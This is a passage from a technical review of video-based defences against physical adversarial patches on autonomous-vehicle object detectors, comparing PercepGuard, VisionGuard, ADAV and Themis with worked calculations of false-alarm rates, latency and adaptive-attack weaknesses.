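Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with two single-frame alarms. NIC checks whether the values inside an image classifier follow their usual patterns, and SCEME checks whether an object fits its surroundings. Both give one result per image, so Man and colleagues combined the results for each track, using either the share of suspicious frames or the longest run of them.

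PercepGuard did better than both SCEME and NIC. In the comparison with SCEME, it detected 98% of attacks with 5% false positives. The comparison with NIC was less fair, since NIC was made for classifiers, not object detectors. NIC also missed attacks that used ordinary photographs, because these don't produce the unusual internal values it detects.

Another experiment shows more directly that SCEME's approach can work over time. Man and colleagues fed SCEME's features from five successive frames into an LSTM, which detected 98% of attacks with 3% false positives. They didn't compare PercepGuard with AdvIT or any other video alarm, so the results don't show which way of using video works best.

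For the road trials, the team mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in another vehicle. In some trials, they replaced the monitor with a projector in the second vehicle. They drove in a parking garage day and night, but on a campus street only at night, because sunlight overwhelmed both devices. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%.

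Both misses involved photographs of people on the monitor while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a believable speed for a pedestrian. PercepGuard detected every optimised patch that changed the truck's label, but the patches did so in only 20% to 52% of trials, depending on the device and type of attack. The adaptive patches were meant to make the boxes move like a person's, but the boxes jumped around instead.

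These trials used small patches, equivalent to 20 by 20 pixels. Man and colleagues estimate that a monitor large enough for the more successful 60 by 60 patch could cost $40,000. Cost is less of an obstacle for printed patches, because a poster of that size is cheap.

### What 5% means on a busy road

PercepGuard's 5% false-positive rate is per track, not per frame, so it wrongly flags about 5 of every 100 objects that the detector has labelled correctly.

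BDD100K's tracking videos contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds each, or 81 objects per clip. If PercepGuard checked all of them and had the same error rate throughout, the expected number of false alarms would be

$$81\times0.05\approx4\ \text{per clip},\qquad\text{or about 6 per minute}.$$

A rate of 5% per frame would be far worse. Each clip contains about 2,060 boxes, so there would be roughly 100 false alarms in 40 seconds.

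Real attacks would also be rare. If an attacker targeted one track in 10,000, PercepGuard would raise about 500 false alarms for each real attack it caught, even if it caught 99% of them.

The car could reduce false alarms by ignoring objects that are distant or well away from its path, or by waiting for several disagreements in a row, as Li and Velipasalar's rule does. However, the 5% figure may be too low for continuous use. It comes from one classification per track, whereas PercepGuard repeats its check whenever a new box arrives, so an object that stays in view has many chances to cause a false alarm. Man and colleagues recommend that the alarm warn the car's planning software, not instruct it to ignore the object.

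### VisionGuard and the claim that patches must flicker

PercepGuard can't check a hidden object because the object has no track. *VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by monitoring the car's own movement. If a patch works in some frames but not in others, the car may repeatedly start and stop braking. VisionGuard looks for this jerky motion.

VisionGuard takes the car's position, heading and speed from GPS and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. It smooths these readings with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with predictions. It then makes two forecasts of the car's motion. One uses readings spread over the last 25 frames to predict the next state, and the other uses the last five frames to predict the next five states.

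If the actual motion differs too much from both forecasts, VisionGuard enters a warning state, typically for 50 steps. It adds up the differences during this period and reports an attack if the total passes a threshold. Otherwise it returns to normal. The warning state is necessary because ordinary braking for a sign or a pedestrian also causes a sudden change.

Han and colleagues argue that physical attacks can't stay consistent as a car approaches, and they offer a theorem in support. Let $q$ be the chance of fooling the detector in one frame, $N$ the number of frames, $d$ the width of the image in pixels, and $\bar d$ the width of the object when the car first sees it. Their upper limit on the chance of fooling every frame can be written as

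$$P_{\max}\le q^{\frac{2N}{d}\left(\left\lfloor\frac{\ln\bar d-\ln d}{\ln q-\ln(3q-1)}\right\rfloor+1\right)}$$

This limit falls exponentially as $N$ grows, but it can fall very slowly. Han and colleagues say the chance of success is extremely small in their example of 70 frames. But for a patch that works in 90% of frames, an image 416 pixels wide and a sign that is initially 22 pixels wide, the exponent is about 1.7 and the limit is 84%. The proof also multiplies the chances for separate frames as if they were independent, although successive views of a sign are nearly identical.

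Their observations are more convincing. They watched the published videos of existing attacks and found none that worked throughout. They also filmed a stop sign while driving towards it from 50 metres away, and it was small in most of the 1,470 frames. Attackers usually sample all sizes equally, so they prepare too little for the small sizes that a camera sees most often. But an attacker could correct this by sampling each size as often as it appears in real driving. The evidence shows only that existing patches flicker, and some newer attacks aim for errors that change coherently from frame to frame.

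In simulation, VisionGuard detected every attack in the main tests, including attacks that hid, relabelled or invented objects. It also detected every attack in nine settings, including rain, fog and twilight. It took 3.1 milliseconds per frame. The code released with *VisionGuard* contains saved data for only one of the attacks, partly because the simulator is no longer maintained, so other researchers can't easily repeat all the tests.

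Han and colleagues also ran PercepGuard on two attacks against a stop sign. It detected none of the hiding attacks, as expected. Surprisingly, it detected every attack that changed the label to a 50 speed-limit sign, even though both signs stand still beside the road. The scoring may explain this, because one suspicious frame or short period in a ten-second run counted as a detection. They report no false-positive rates for this comparison, so it's hard to know how many of these alarms were due to the attack.

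VisionGuard's alarms come late because it can detect an attack only after the car reacts badly. In one simulated hiding attack, the warning came in frame 35 and the alarm in frame 65. At ten frames a second, that's a delay of three seconds, in which a car at 36 km/h travels 30 metres. If a patch hid a sign in every frame, the car could drive past smoothly and never trigger the alarm.

The outdoor tests used a small robotic vehicle that started 10 metres from a stop sign and moved at 5 metres per second. VisionGuard detected the attack in all 30 runs. It raised a false alarm for 3.3% of the clean signs on the right of the road and for none on the left. The alarms came in frame 40 at 30 frames a second, when a vehicle still moving at its initial speed would be 3.3 metres from the sign. In other tests, heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road caused false alarms. The method also relies on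 trustworthy GPS and inertial readings, and Han and colleagues limited their claims to stationary patches.

### What the car can do after an alarm

VisionGuard responds to an attack by ignoring further driving commands and making the car slow down or stop. That may be sensible near a hidden stop sign, but on a highway it could cause the sudden braking that an attacker wants when they make a car look like a person. A pattern that reliably set off the alarm might be enough, even if it didn't fool the detector consistently.

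Li and Velipasalar suggest handing control to a human or using the tracker's predictions. In the stop-sign example, an alarm in frame 33 would leave a driver 18.5 metres, or less than two seconds at the car's current speed, to understand the problem and act. The tracker could predict the position of a sign it had tracked earlier, but it would have no record of a pedestrian who stepped into view after the patch took effect.

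Man and colleagues propose using the class PercepGuard predicts to help correct the detector's label. If a patch made the detector label a car as a person, PercepGuard's LSTM could restore the label "car", which might prevent needless braking. But the LSTM distinguishes only a few broad classes and misclassifies about one in 20 ordinary objects. If attacks were rare and it always overruled the detector, it would introduce far more errors than it fixed.

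None of these responses removes the patch. To run the detector on a clean image, the car has to know which pixels to cover. AdvIT gives one score for the whole frame, and VisionGuard monitors only the car's motion. PercepGuard identifies a suspicious object, but the patch may be somewhere else.

An alarm can still be useful if it triggers a slower defence, as AdROD does when a tracked object vanishes. A false alarm then leads to some extra computation instead of an emergency stop.

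## ADAV: comparing each frame with one from half a second earlier

ADAV (Adversarial Defense for Autonomous Vehicles) checks for a patch by comparing the detector's output for the current frame with its output for the frame half a second earlier. If the two differ too much, ADAV finds the pixels responsible, blanks them out and runs the detector again. Mu designed it against patches that make a detector miss most or all of the objects in view. The work began as a science-fair project, according to *Adversarial Patches and Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

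### What ADAV compares

Mu's detector, YOLOv5s, takes an image of 640 by 640 pixels and proposes 25,200 boxes. According to its developer, Ultralytics, the detector places them on three grids with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, one for the probability that it contains an object, and one for each class. Mu trained the detector on BDD100K, which has ten classes, so each box has 15 numbers and each frame has 378,000.

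ADAV calculates the mean squared error between this list and the stored list from half a second earlier:

$$E_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_{t,j}-r_j\right)^2$$

Here $y_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the current output, $r_j$ is the corresponding number in the reference output, and $n$ is the length of each output. If $E_t$ exceeds a threshold $k$, ADAV raises an alarm. The check needs no extra inference pass, because the reference output is already in memory.

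Unlike AdvIT, ADAV does not correct for motion. In the stop-sign example, the car advances five metres in half a second. Between frames 21 and 31, the sign moves 26 pixels to the right, or about three cells of the finest grid, so the boxes that described it in frame 21 describe whatever is beside it in frame 31. Even a perfect detector would produce a sizeable error with no patch on the road. Between frames 50 and 60, the sign moves 250 pixels, so this error grows just as the patch becomes large enough to matter.

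Mu reports an average error of 25.5 between clean frames and 46.9 when one of the two frames contains a patch. Probabilities can't change by more than 1, so they can't account for averages this large. Either the box coordinates, measured in pixels, make up most of the error, or ADAV compares the scores before the detector converts them into probabilities, but Mu doesn't specify which.

In either case, the error is averaged over the whole scene, so ADAV is poorly suited to detecting a single hidden object. Suppose 30 of the 25,200 boxes describe the stop sign. To raise the average from 25.5 to 36, the squared error in those 30 boxes would have to rise by 8,820 per number. That requires differences of around 94, compared with about 5 between typical clean frames. ADAV would probably miss a patch that hides only the sign it is stuck to.

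### False alarms and misses at a threshold of 36

Mu gives a standard deviation of 6.2 for the clean errors and 4.7 for the patched ones, but no value for $k$. A threshold of 36, roughly halfway between the two averages, shows what these figures would imply. The calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that both sets of errors follow a normal distribution:

$$P(\text{false alarm})=P\!\left(Z>\frac{36-25.5}{6.2}\right)=P(Z>1.69)\approx 4.5\%$$

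$$P(\text{miss})=P\!\left(Z<\frac{36-46.9}{4.7}\right)=P(Z<-2.32)\approx 1.0\%$$

The measured results are worse. Mu reports them separately for patches above and below 0.8 times the training size, which was 200 by 200 pixels, or 9.8% of the image.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Misses | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, $k=36$ | – | – | 0.99 | 1% | 4.5% |
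| Measured, patch scale above 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 5% | 19% |
| Measured, patch scale below 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 48% | 19% |

Here precision is the share of alarms, rather than boxes, that are correct, and recall is the share of attacked frames, rather than objects, that are detected. Mu doesn't report false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, and are about 19% in both rows.

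A different threshold can't explain the gap. If the errors were normally distributed, a $k$ of about 31 would give a false-alarm rate of 19% but miss almost no patches. A $k$ of about 39 would give a miss rate of 5% but cause false alarms in fewer than 2% of clean frames. The errors in the test must have overlapped more than the reported averages and deviations suggest. For example, when a car turns at a junction, nearly every box changes within half a second even without an attack.

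Mu's argument that small patches matter less because they do less damage holds for patches meant to blank out the whole scene. But the patch on the stop sign is only 60 pixels wide in frame 60, when the car is five metres away, while a scale of 0.8 is 160 pixels. ADAV's recall would stay at or below its weaker figure of 0.52 throughout an approach like that.

A fixed $k$ also treats an empty motorway and a busy junction alike. *AD$^2$* instead proposes a transformer network that takes image features from three cameras at two successive time steps and learns from labelled examples which changes are normal.

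### From the error to the pixels

After an alarm, ADAV calculates how much $E_t$ would change if each pixel changed slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient for pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial E_t}{\partial x_p}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_{t,j}-r_j\right)\frac{\partial y_{t,j}}{\partial x_p}$$

The first factor is the difference between the current output and the reference, and the second is the pixel's influence on that output. An output that matches the reference contributes nothing, however sensitive it is to the pixel. The result is a saliency map, an image that shows how strongly each pixel affects a chosen quantity. In most saliency maps, that quantity is a class score. ADAV's most original feature is that it uses the inconsistency between two frames instead, so the map should not highlight a parked car that the detector reports the same way in both.

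Individual gradients are noisy, so ADAV sums them over regions of 20 by 20 pixels, spaced five pixels apart. Mu calls each sum a suspicion score. *Jujutsu* (2021) had already smoothed a saliency map in a similar way to find patches in single images, on the grounds that high values are packed more densely in a patch than in ordinary features. Small regions also let the mask follow an irregular outline, and masking one by mistake hides little of the image.

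ADAV masks every region whose score exceeds

$$n_{\text{mask}}=\tilde x+\lambda Q$$

where $\tilde x$ is the median suspicion score in the image, $Q$ is the interquartile range (the gap between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking), and $\lambda$ is a constant. The threshold adapts to each image, since gradients are larger in some scenes than in others. Mu expects it to prevent harm after many false alarms. A sudden change in lighting, for instance, affects the whole image, so no region should stand out and ADAV should mask nothing.

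Suppose ordinary regions score about 1, with an interquartile range of 0.4, and regions inside a patch score 10. With $\lambda=5$, the threshold is 3 and ADAV masks the patch. But the rule relies on the patch being a small part of the image. At twice its training size, the patch measures 400 by 400 pixels and contains 38% of the regions. The upper quartile is then 10, which raises the interquartile range to about 9 and the threshold to about 46, so ADAV masks nothing. With these scores, any $\lambda$ above about 1 would leave the entire patch unmasked.

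This problem begins when the patch contains a quarter of the regions, at a scale of about 1.6. The scale of Mu's test patches followed a sine curve between 0.2 and 2, so it was above 1.6 for 31% of each cycle. Some of the damage that remained after masking may come from those frames. Mu does not report Mask-IoU, so there is no direct measurement of how well ADAV located patches of any size.

It is also unclear whether guided backpropagation, which Mu uses to produce the saliency map, works as intended on YOLOv5. The method cleans up the map by discarding negative gradients wherever they pass through a ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative values with zero. YOLOv5 doesn't use plain ReLUs. Its early versions used two related functions, LeakyReLU and Hardswish, and version 4.0 replaced both with SiLU, according to the release notes by Jocher, Stoken and colleagues in *ultralytics/yolov5*.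 Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that guided backpropagation behaves like the ordinary gradient on a detector without ReLUs. Unless Mu adapted the method, ADAV may be using the noisier map that the ordinary gradient produces.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the quality of a map depends more on the detector than on the saliency method, and YOLOv5 was not among the three detectors they tested. A map might also reflect the content of the image rather than how the network processed it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that some methods produce maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Such a map might still highlight a garish patch, but it would also highlight railings and foliage.

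### The test on 200 videos

Mu optimised one patch to lower the confidence of every box, then selected 100 BDD100K clips at random and made an attacked copy of each. In each copy, the patch appears at a random time 1 to 10 seconds in and stays until the end. It drifts between random points in the image while its size changes. The 200 videos contain 240,000 frames, or 133 minutes of video.

The comparison included LGS, JPEG compression and Universal Defense Frame, which surrounds each image with a border of pixels trained to counteract patches.

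| Defence | mAP under attack | mAP on clean video | Frames per second under attack | Frames per second on clean video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.41 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal Defense Frame | 0.20 | 0.43 | 62 | 63 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovered 0.14 of the 0.24 mAP that the detector lost to the patch (58%), and it had the highest mAP of the four defences on both kinds of video. Some of the remaining loss can't be recovered, because a patch that fills up to 39% of the image hides real objects. Mu didn't test the videos with a harmless patch of the same size, so we can't tell how close ADAV's score of 0.36 is to the best achievable.

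ADAV's result on clean frames depends on its alarm, because it builds a saliency map only after an alarm and so leaves most clean frames unchanged. Digital watermarking, an earlier defence, masks the densest part of a saliency map in every image. When Naseer and colleagues tested it, it cut a classifier's accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 52.8%. They explain that when there is no patch, the map highlights the real object.

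The mAP figures may be less precise than 240,000 frames suggest. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes boxes drawn on one frame of each clip, at the tenth second, and on five frames a second in 2,000 tracking videos. A random sample of 100 from the 100,000 clips would include about two tracking videos. Mu doesn't say which labels the scores used, and unless they came from elsewhere, each score may rest on a few hundred frames. The gain from 0.22 to 0.36 is probably too big to be chance, but the loss of 0.02 on clean video could be.

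### Where the time goes

On attacked video, ADAV takes 50 milliseconds per frame, 3.15 times as long as the undefended detector. Three passes through the network account for nearly all of this time. ADAV runs the detector forward on the original image, traces the error backward to the pixels, and runs the detector forward again on the masked image.

A backward run in training takes about twice as much computation as a forward run, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Half of that computation works out how to adjust the network's weights, which ADAV leaves unchanged. ADAV needs only the other half, which carries the error back through the layers, so its backward run takes about as much computation as a forward one. Three runs at 15.9 milliseconds come to 47.6, leaving 2.4 milliseconds for the region scores, the mask and everything else. If the 20 frames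 a second is an average that includes missed attacks, which skip the last two steps, a detected attack would take somewhat longer than 50 milliseconds to process.

On clean video, ADAV takes 17.9 milliseconds per frame (56 frames a second), 2 milliseconds more than the detector alone. That speed is hard to reconcile with the false-alarm rate of 19%. Each false alarm should add about 34 milliseconds, so false alarms in 19% of frames would slow ADAV to about 45 frames a second. Even if the comparison with the reference took no time, ADAV could run at 56 frames a second only with false alarms in at most 6% of frames, close to the 4.5% in the illustration. The detection results and the speed may come from different selections of frames. A clean frame has no patch scale, so it isn't clear which clean frames Mu counted in each row of the detection results.

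Mu describes ADAV as running in real time, and on clean video it does. Under attack it can't keep up with BDD100K's 30 frames a second, so the car would have to skip a third of the frames. LGS, at 35 frames a second, would keep up. On the same hardware, a T4 data-centre processor, ADAV could just keep up with a camera recording 20 frames a second, but would leave no time for other work.

### When the reference is wrong

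ADAV keeps the last half second of outputs in a queue, which is 15 outputs at 30 frames a second. It adds the current output to the queue unless there is an alarm, in which case it adds the output for the masked image instead. Each output in the queue becomes the reference for a frame half a second later, so the quality of ADAV's decisions depends on its earlier decisions.

At the start of a video, ADAV has no earlier decisions to use, so it assumes that the first half second is clean, although Mu suggests that LGS could filter those frames. A patch in view from the start would affect every reference. The test did not measure what happens when the assumption is false, because no patch appeared during the first second.

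A missed patch causes the same problem later. Suppose the patch in the stop-sign example suppresses everything in view from frame 31, and ADAV misses it in that frame. The nearly empty output joins the queue as a clean reference. Ten frames later, ADAV compares the output for frame 41 with it. Both are nearly empty, so they agree, and ADAV stores the new output as another clean reference. The error can repeat in frame 51 and every tenth frame after that.

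The test results suggest that one miss doesn't always cause all the later checks that depend on it to fail. The attacks lasted at least 30 seconds, so recall could hardly have stayed at 0.95 for large patches if it always did. There are two likely reasons. A small patch that ADAV misses may do so little damage that the output is still a usable reference. Mu's patches also kept moving and changing size, so the outputs for two attacked frames may have differed enough to raise the alarm anyway.

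A patch on a real road would probably be harder to catch, because it comes into view small and grows. Mu's patches appeared suddenly, often at a large size. Squaring the differences makes this important. A full-strength patch adds 21.4 to the average error, from 25.5 to 46.9. If the effect builds up evenly over one second, only half of it falls within any half-second comparison, and half the difference adds a quarter of the squared error:

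$$25.5+\frac{21.4}{4}\approx 30.9$$

That is below a threshold of 36, so most frames would pass as clean and join the queue, each slightly more corrupted than the one before. By the time the patch is at full strength, the references contain most of its effect. This calculation assumes that the patch's effect is unrelated to the ordinary changes between frames, but it shows that an attack has to slow down only a little to get most of its frames past the threshold.

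Contamination can also make ADAV hide real objects. Suppose the queue holds half a second of nearly empty outputs when the car passes the patch. The detector then detects other cars and pedestrians again, so its correct output differs sharply from the reference. ADAV searches for the pixels responsible for the change, which are those showing the cars and pedestrians. If their regions stand out enough, ADAV masks them and stores the resulting output as clean.

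Even without an attack, an object that has just appeared is at risk in the same way. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van would rarely raise the average error enough to trigger the alarm. But if the error is already high because the car is turning, the pedestrian may be the most suspicious thing in the image. The high clean mAP suggests that ADAV seldom makes this mistake, though mAP gives no extra weight to objects that have just appeared, and a car must often react to those fastest.

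ADAV has no rule for detecting that its references have gone wrong and starting again, whereas ACAT has an explicit reset. Adding a reset to ADAV would not be simple, because it would then need another half second of output known to be clean. One way to get this would be to run a single-frame defence for that half second, as Mu suggests for the start of a drive.

### An attacker who knows about ADAV

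Mu tested no adaptive attack. The paper correctly argues that even a patch that changes over time must pass the consistency check, but passing it may not be difficult. An attacker could add $E_t$ to the quantity the optimisation minimises, or show the patch on a screen and fade it in over a second or two.

The method of locating the patch may also be vulnerable. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked digital watermarking, the single-image defence most similar to ADAV's masking step. Against ordinary patches covering 2% of the image, the protected classifier was right 56% of the time. They then optimised patches against the classifier with the defence included, calculating gradients as if the masking step left the image unchanged, and accuracy fell to 13%.

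ADAV would be harder to attack in one respect, because its map depends on the reference frame as well as the current one, and an attacker can't know exactly what the car's camera recorded half a second earlier. But Expectation Over Transformation was designed for that kind of uncertainty. An attacker could average over pairs of frames from many driving videos as easily as over single images.

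## Themis: finding the patch on every tenth frame and moving the mask by optical flow

One missed patch can corrupt ADAV's references for a long time. Themis limits that kind of damage by starting afresh on a fixed schedule. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, designed it to search for a patch on one frame in ten, which they call a key frame. On the nine frames in between, it uses optical flow to move the result of the search to where the patch should now be. (This is a different team from the one that built VisionGuard.)

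### Finding the patch on a key frame

Themis searches the output of the network's first layer for the patch. Han and colleagues took the 200 strongest values in that layer for each of 12,000 images of people and grouped them by position. These values formed a single cluster in about 86% of the images with a patch, and more than three clusters in about 80% of the clean images.

The search marks every position whose value exceeds 75% of the highest value in the layer. It then slides a window the size of the largest expected patch across the grid, one position at a time, and flags the window as a candidate if more than 85% of its positions are marked. Where flagged windows overlap by more than 30%, it keeps only the central one.

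It isn't clear what the 85% is a share of. If it is a share of the positions in the window, a patch half as wide as the window can never qualify, because it fills only a quarter of it. If it is a share of all the marked positions in the image, small patches can qualify, but there will seldom be more than one candidate.

A cluster of strong values may also come from something harmless, such as a headlight. Z-Mask uses the deep layers to tell such clusters from patches, whereas Themis blanks each candidate in turn and reruns the network. Suppose a patch makes the network label a stop sign "truck", and the search flags the patch, a headlight and a shop window. The network still outputs "truck" when Themis blanks the headlight or the window, but "stop sign" when it blanks the patch. Because only that result differs from the others, Themis treats the region it blanked as the patch and keeps the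 label "stop sign". If no single result differs from the rest, it treats the image as clean and uses the majority label.

With only one candidate, any change in the label counts as evidence of a patch. This could cause a false alarm if the candidate is a real stop sign, because blanking the sign also changes the label. Such errors were rare in the images that Han and colleagues used, where 97.4% of clean objects were still detected after the strongest clusters were blanked. Two patches are a more serious problem, because if each can fool the network alone, blanking one leaves the other working, so no result stands out and the wrong label wins the vote.

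Han and colleagues describe how the vote works when each image has one label. But a detector outputs a list of boxes for a street scene, and they don't explain how Themis compares two lists.

### Moving the mask, or moving cleaned features

Themis uses the displacement $(dx, dy)$ that optical flow gives for each pixel to predict the values in a later frame from those in the key frame:

$$V(x+dx,\;y+dy,\;k+1)=V(x,\;y,\;k)$$

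Here $k$ is the key frame, and $V$ is an image value in one version of the system and a feature value in the other.

The image-based version of Themis moves the mask to the predicted patch area in the new frame, blanks that area, and runs the detector once on what remains. Each frame between key frames therefore needs one ordinary detector pass plus the flow estimate.

The feature-based version builds on a method for making video networks faster. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Flow for Video Recognition*, split a network into a large part that extracts features and a small part that turns them into an output. The large part runs only on key frames. For every other frame, the system shifts the key frame's features according to the optical flow and runs only the small part. If there is one key frame in every $l$ frames, and each of the others costs a fraction $r$ of a full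 run, the speed-up is

$$s=\frac{l}{1+(l-1)\,r}$$

One of Zhu and colleagues' flow networks needs about 1/12.7 of the computation of the feature network, so with $l=10$ the formula gives a speed-up of about 5.9. They trained the parts together, and on Cityscapes they tripled the speed while mIoU fell only from 0.711 to 0.700.

Themis adds one step to this method. It blanks the patch on the key frame before extracting the features, so the features it shifts are already clean.

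The two versions handle objects that come into view just after a key frame differently. In the image-based version, the detector processes a new patch immediately, and the patch may fool it until the next search. In the feature-based version, the detector doesn't process the new image at all, so the patch can affect it only by corrupting the optical flow. However, this also means the detector can't detect a pedestrian who steps out at that moment.

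### Making the reruns cheaper

Each candidate requires another run of the network, but blanking a square of 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224 leaves 95% of the pixels unchanged. Themis saves the results of the first run and recalculates only the part that the blanking affects. In the first layer, this part is a region of 53 by 53, slightly larger than the square because each output value depends on neighbouring pixels.

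The affected region grows in later layers, so less of the computation there can be reused. YOLOv3 can reuse 98.4% of the computation in its first layer. Over whole networks, reuse cut the time to process the blanked images by 53% on average, ranging from 29% for RetinaNet to 74% for Faster R-CNN.

Han and colleagues also designed circuits to add to a neural-network chip. One runs the window search while the network is still processing the original image. When the window moves one column, the circuit subtracts the leaving column's count and adds the entering column's, instead of recounting the whole window. A small buffer holds the values around each candidate for reuse, and a third circuit compares the labels. Together they add 1.08% to the hardware.

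These savings matter because the alternatives are very slow. Han and colleagues report that an earlier defence, which slides a mask over the entire image, takes 1,446 seconds to process one small image on comparable hardware, and they rule out ObjectSeeker because it is also too slow.

### Results on still images and on people in adversarial T-shirts

For still images, Han and colleagues pasted patches onto objects that the network had recognised correctly. The table gives the share of these objects that it still recognised afterwards. The last column gives the share of the true patch area that the predicted area covered. Unlike Mask-IoU, this measure does not penalise masking too much.

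| Image set | No defence | LGS | Themis | Patch area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC (people) | 11.9% | 71.9% | 96.2% | 72% |
| LSP (people) | 6.8% | 23.3% | 91.3% | 81% |
| MS COCO (everyday scenes) | 22.8% | 70.8% | 91.4% | 50% |
| ImageNet (single objects) | 14.0% | 59.1% | 85.8% | 88% |

On MS COCO, Themis covered only half of the patch area on average but restored 91.4% of the detections. Zheng and colleagues also found that mask accuracy was only loosely related to protection. A mask that drifts slightly as the system moves it may therefore still break the attack.

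The video tests used clips from *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) rather than driving scenes. The clips, filmed indoors and outdoors with a phone, show people walking in a shirt printed with a patch that hides them from the YOLOv2 detector.

Without a defence, the detection rate was 4.4% in the image-based system and 4.8% in the feature-based one. With Themis, every version had a detection rate above 93.8%, and the versions that used optical flow were within five percentage points of a full search on every frame. mAP, averaged over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95, rose from 0.03 in the image-based system and 0.05 in the feature-based one to between 0.53 and 0.68.

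Moving the mask by optical flow lowered mAP by less than 0.03 compared with searching every frame, while moving the features lowered it by 0.15. The feature-based version did about as well as a full search when a box needed an IoU of only 0.5 to count as correct, so it found the people but placed their boxes less precisely. An error in the optical flow moves every box in the feature-based version but only the mask in the image-based version.

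The undefended detection rate of 4.4% is surprisingly low. In the physical tests in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, the shirt fooled YOLOv2 in 57% of frames and failed in about 43%. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used clips in which the shirt worked especially well. If so, the improvement on a typical clip would be smaller. They list no video test without the shirt, so the effect of Themis on clean video is unknown.

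The clips are also easier than driving in that people walking a few metres from the camera don't move far between frames, unlike a sign close to a moving car. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and poorly beyond 7, and its patch covered 2% of the image on average.

### What a search on one frame in ten costs

Searching every frame takes 3.3 times as long as running the undefended detector. If one frame in ten takes 3.3 units of time and the other nine take one unit each, the average is

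$$0.9\times1+0.1\times3.3=1.23$$

or 23% more than with no defence. The reported overheads for the image-based version are 25.0% for YOLOv2, 22.9% for Faster R-CNN, 17.7% for YOLOv3 and 15.5% for RetinaNet. The calculation leaves out the time for optical flow, so the real figures ought to be above 23%, but three of the four are below it. The 3.3 is a single figure for all four detectors, and a key frame probably costs some of them less.

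In simulation, the image-based version of Themis processed about 36 frames a second and the feature-based version 59. On a real programmable chip with YOLOv2, they processed 22 and 35 frames a second. The chip maker's own demonstration, which had no defense, processed 24.

Processing time varies widely around these averages. At 36 frames a second, the average frame takes 27.8 milliseconds, so by the same arithmetic an ordinary frame takes about 23 and a key frame about 75. With a camera recording 30 frames a second, the system would fall about 41 milliseconds behind on each key frame and need about four ordinary frames to catch up. The result would therefore be late when Themis has new information about a patch.

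### How long a new patch stays unmasked

In the worst case, a patch appears just after a key frame, and the image-based version leaves it unmasked for nine frames, or 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in that time. A patch that appears at a random moment stays unmasked for 4.5 frames on average, during which the car travels about 2.1 metres.

A gap of nine frames can be enough to do harm, because the tracker that Li and Velipasalar considered deletes an object after three frames without a detection. If the search misses the patch on the next key frame, perhaps because the patch is still small, the gap grows to 19 frames and 8.8 metres.

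More frequent key frames shorten the gap but cost more time. The table uses the same 3.3 figure and the same speeds.

| Key frame every | Extra time | Longest gap | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 46% | 4 frames (0.13 s) | 1.9 m |
| 10 frames | 23% | 9 frames (0.30 s) | 4.2 m |
| 20 frames | 11.5% | 19 frames (0.63 s) | 8.8 m |

With a fixed schedule, Themis takes this time to search even on an empty road. If the mask slips off the patch one frame after a search, Themis also leaves it there for eight more frames. A defence that restarts when its mask fails, as ACAT does, could respond at once and would not have to search while the mask is working. Zhu and colleagues likewise thought that a new key frame should ideally come when the image changes drastically, but they used a fixed interval for simplicity. Themis can work with an adaptive schedule, but Han and colleagues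 left the choice of key frames outside the scope of their work.

But if the system doesn't detect that the mask has failed, a triggered restart never happens and the error can last indefinitely. With a search every tenth frame, a mask that wrongly covers a pedestrian lasts at most ten frames unless the next search repeats the mistake. A system could do both, restarting as soon as it detects a failure and also searching on a schedule in case it misses one.

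Regular restarts don't help if the attack works equally well after each one. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) showed this in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* for networks that learn to follow an object's mask through a video. Their attack remained effective even when they regularly supplied the correct mask, although it digitally altered the whole image rather than adding a patch.

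An attacker might also exploit the schedule by showing the patch only between key frames. This would require a screen instead of a printed patch, and the attacker would have to know which frames the car searches and synchronise the screen with the car's camera.

### A patch optimised to escape the search

Han and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that adds a penalty for strong first-layer values:

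$$\text{loss}=-\log \Pr\big(h(x_p)=y_p\big)+\alpha\sum\,(w_1 * p)$$

The first term makes the network $h$ give the patched image $x_p$ the attacker's chosen label $y_p$. In the second term, $w_1$ stands for the first layer's filters and $p$ for the patch, so the sum measures how strongly that layer responds to the patch. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on keeping the patch hidden.

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.01 lowered Themis's detection rate to 82.1% and the share of images in which it recovered the correct object to 82.0%. But the attack success rate also dropped to 7.9%, so the patch became harder to find mainly by becoming largely ineffective. Rossolini and colleagues saw the same trade-off with Z-Mask, which makes the result more believable. LGS did much worse in a comparable test, where a smoother patch cut its detection rate from 59.1% to 19.8% while the attack stayed strong.

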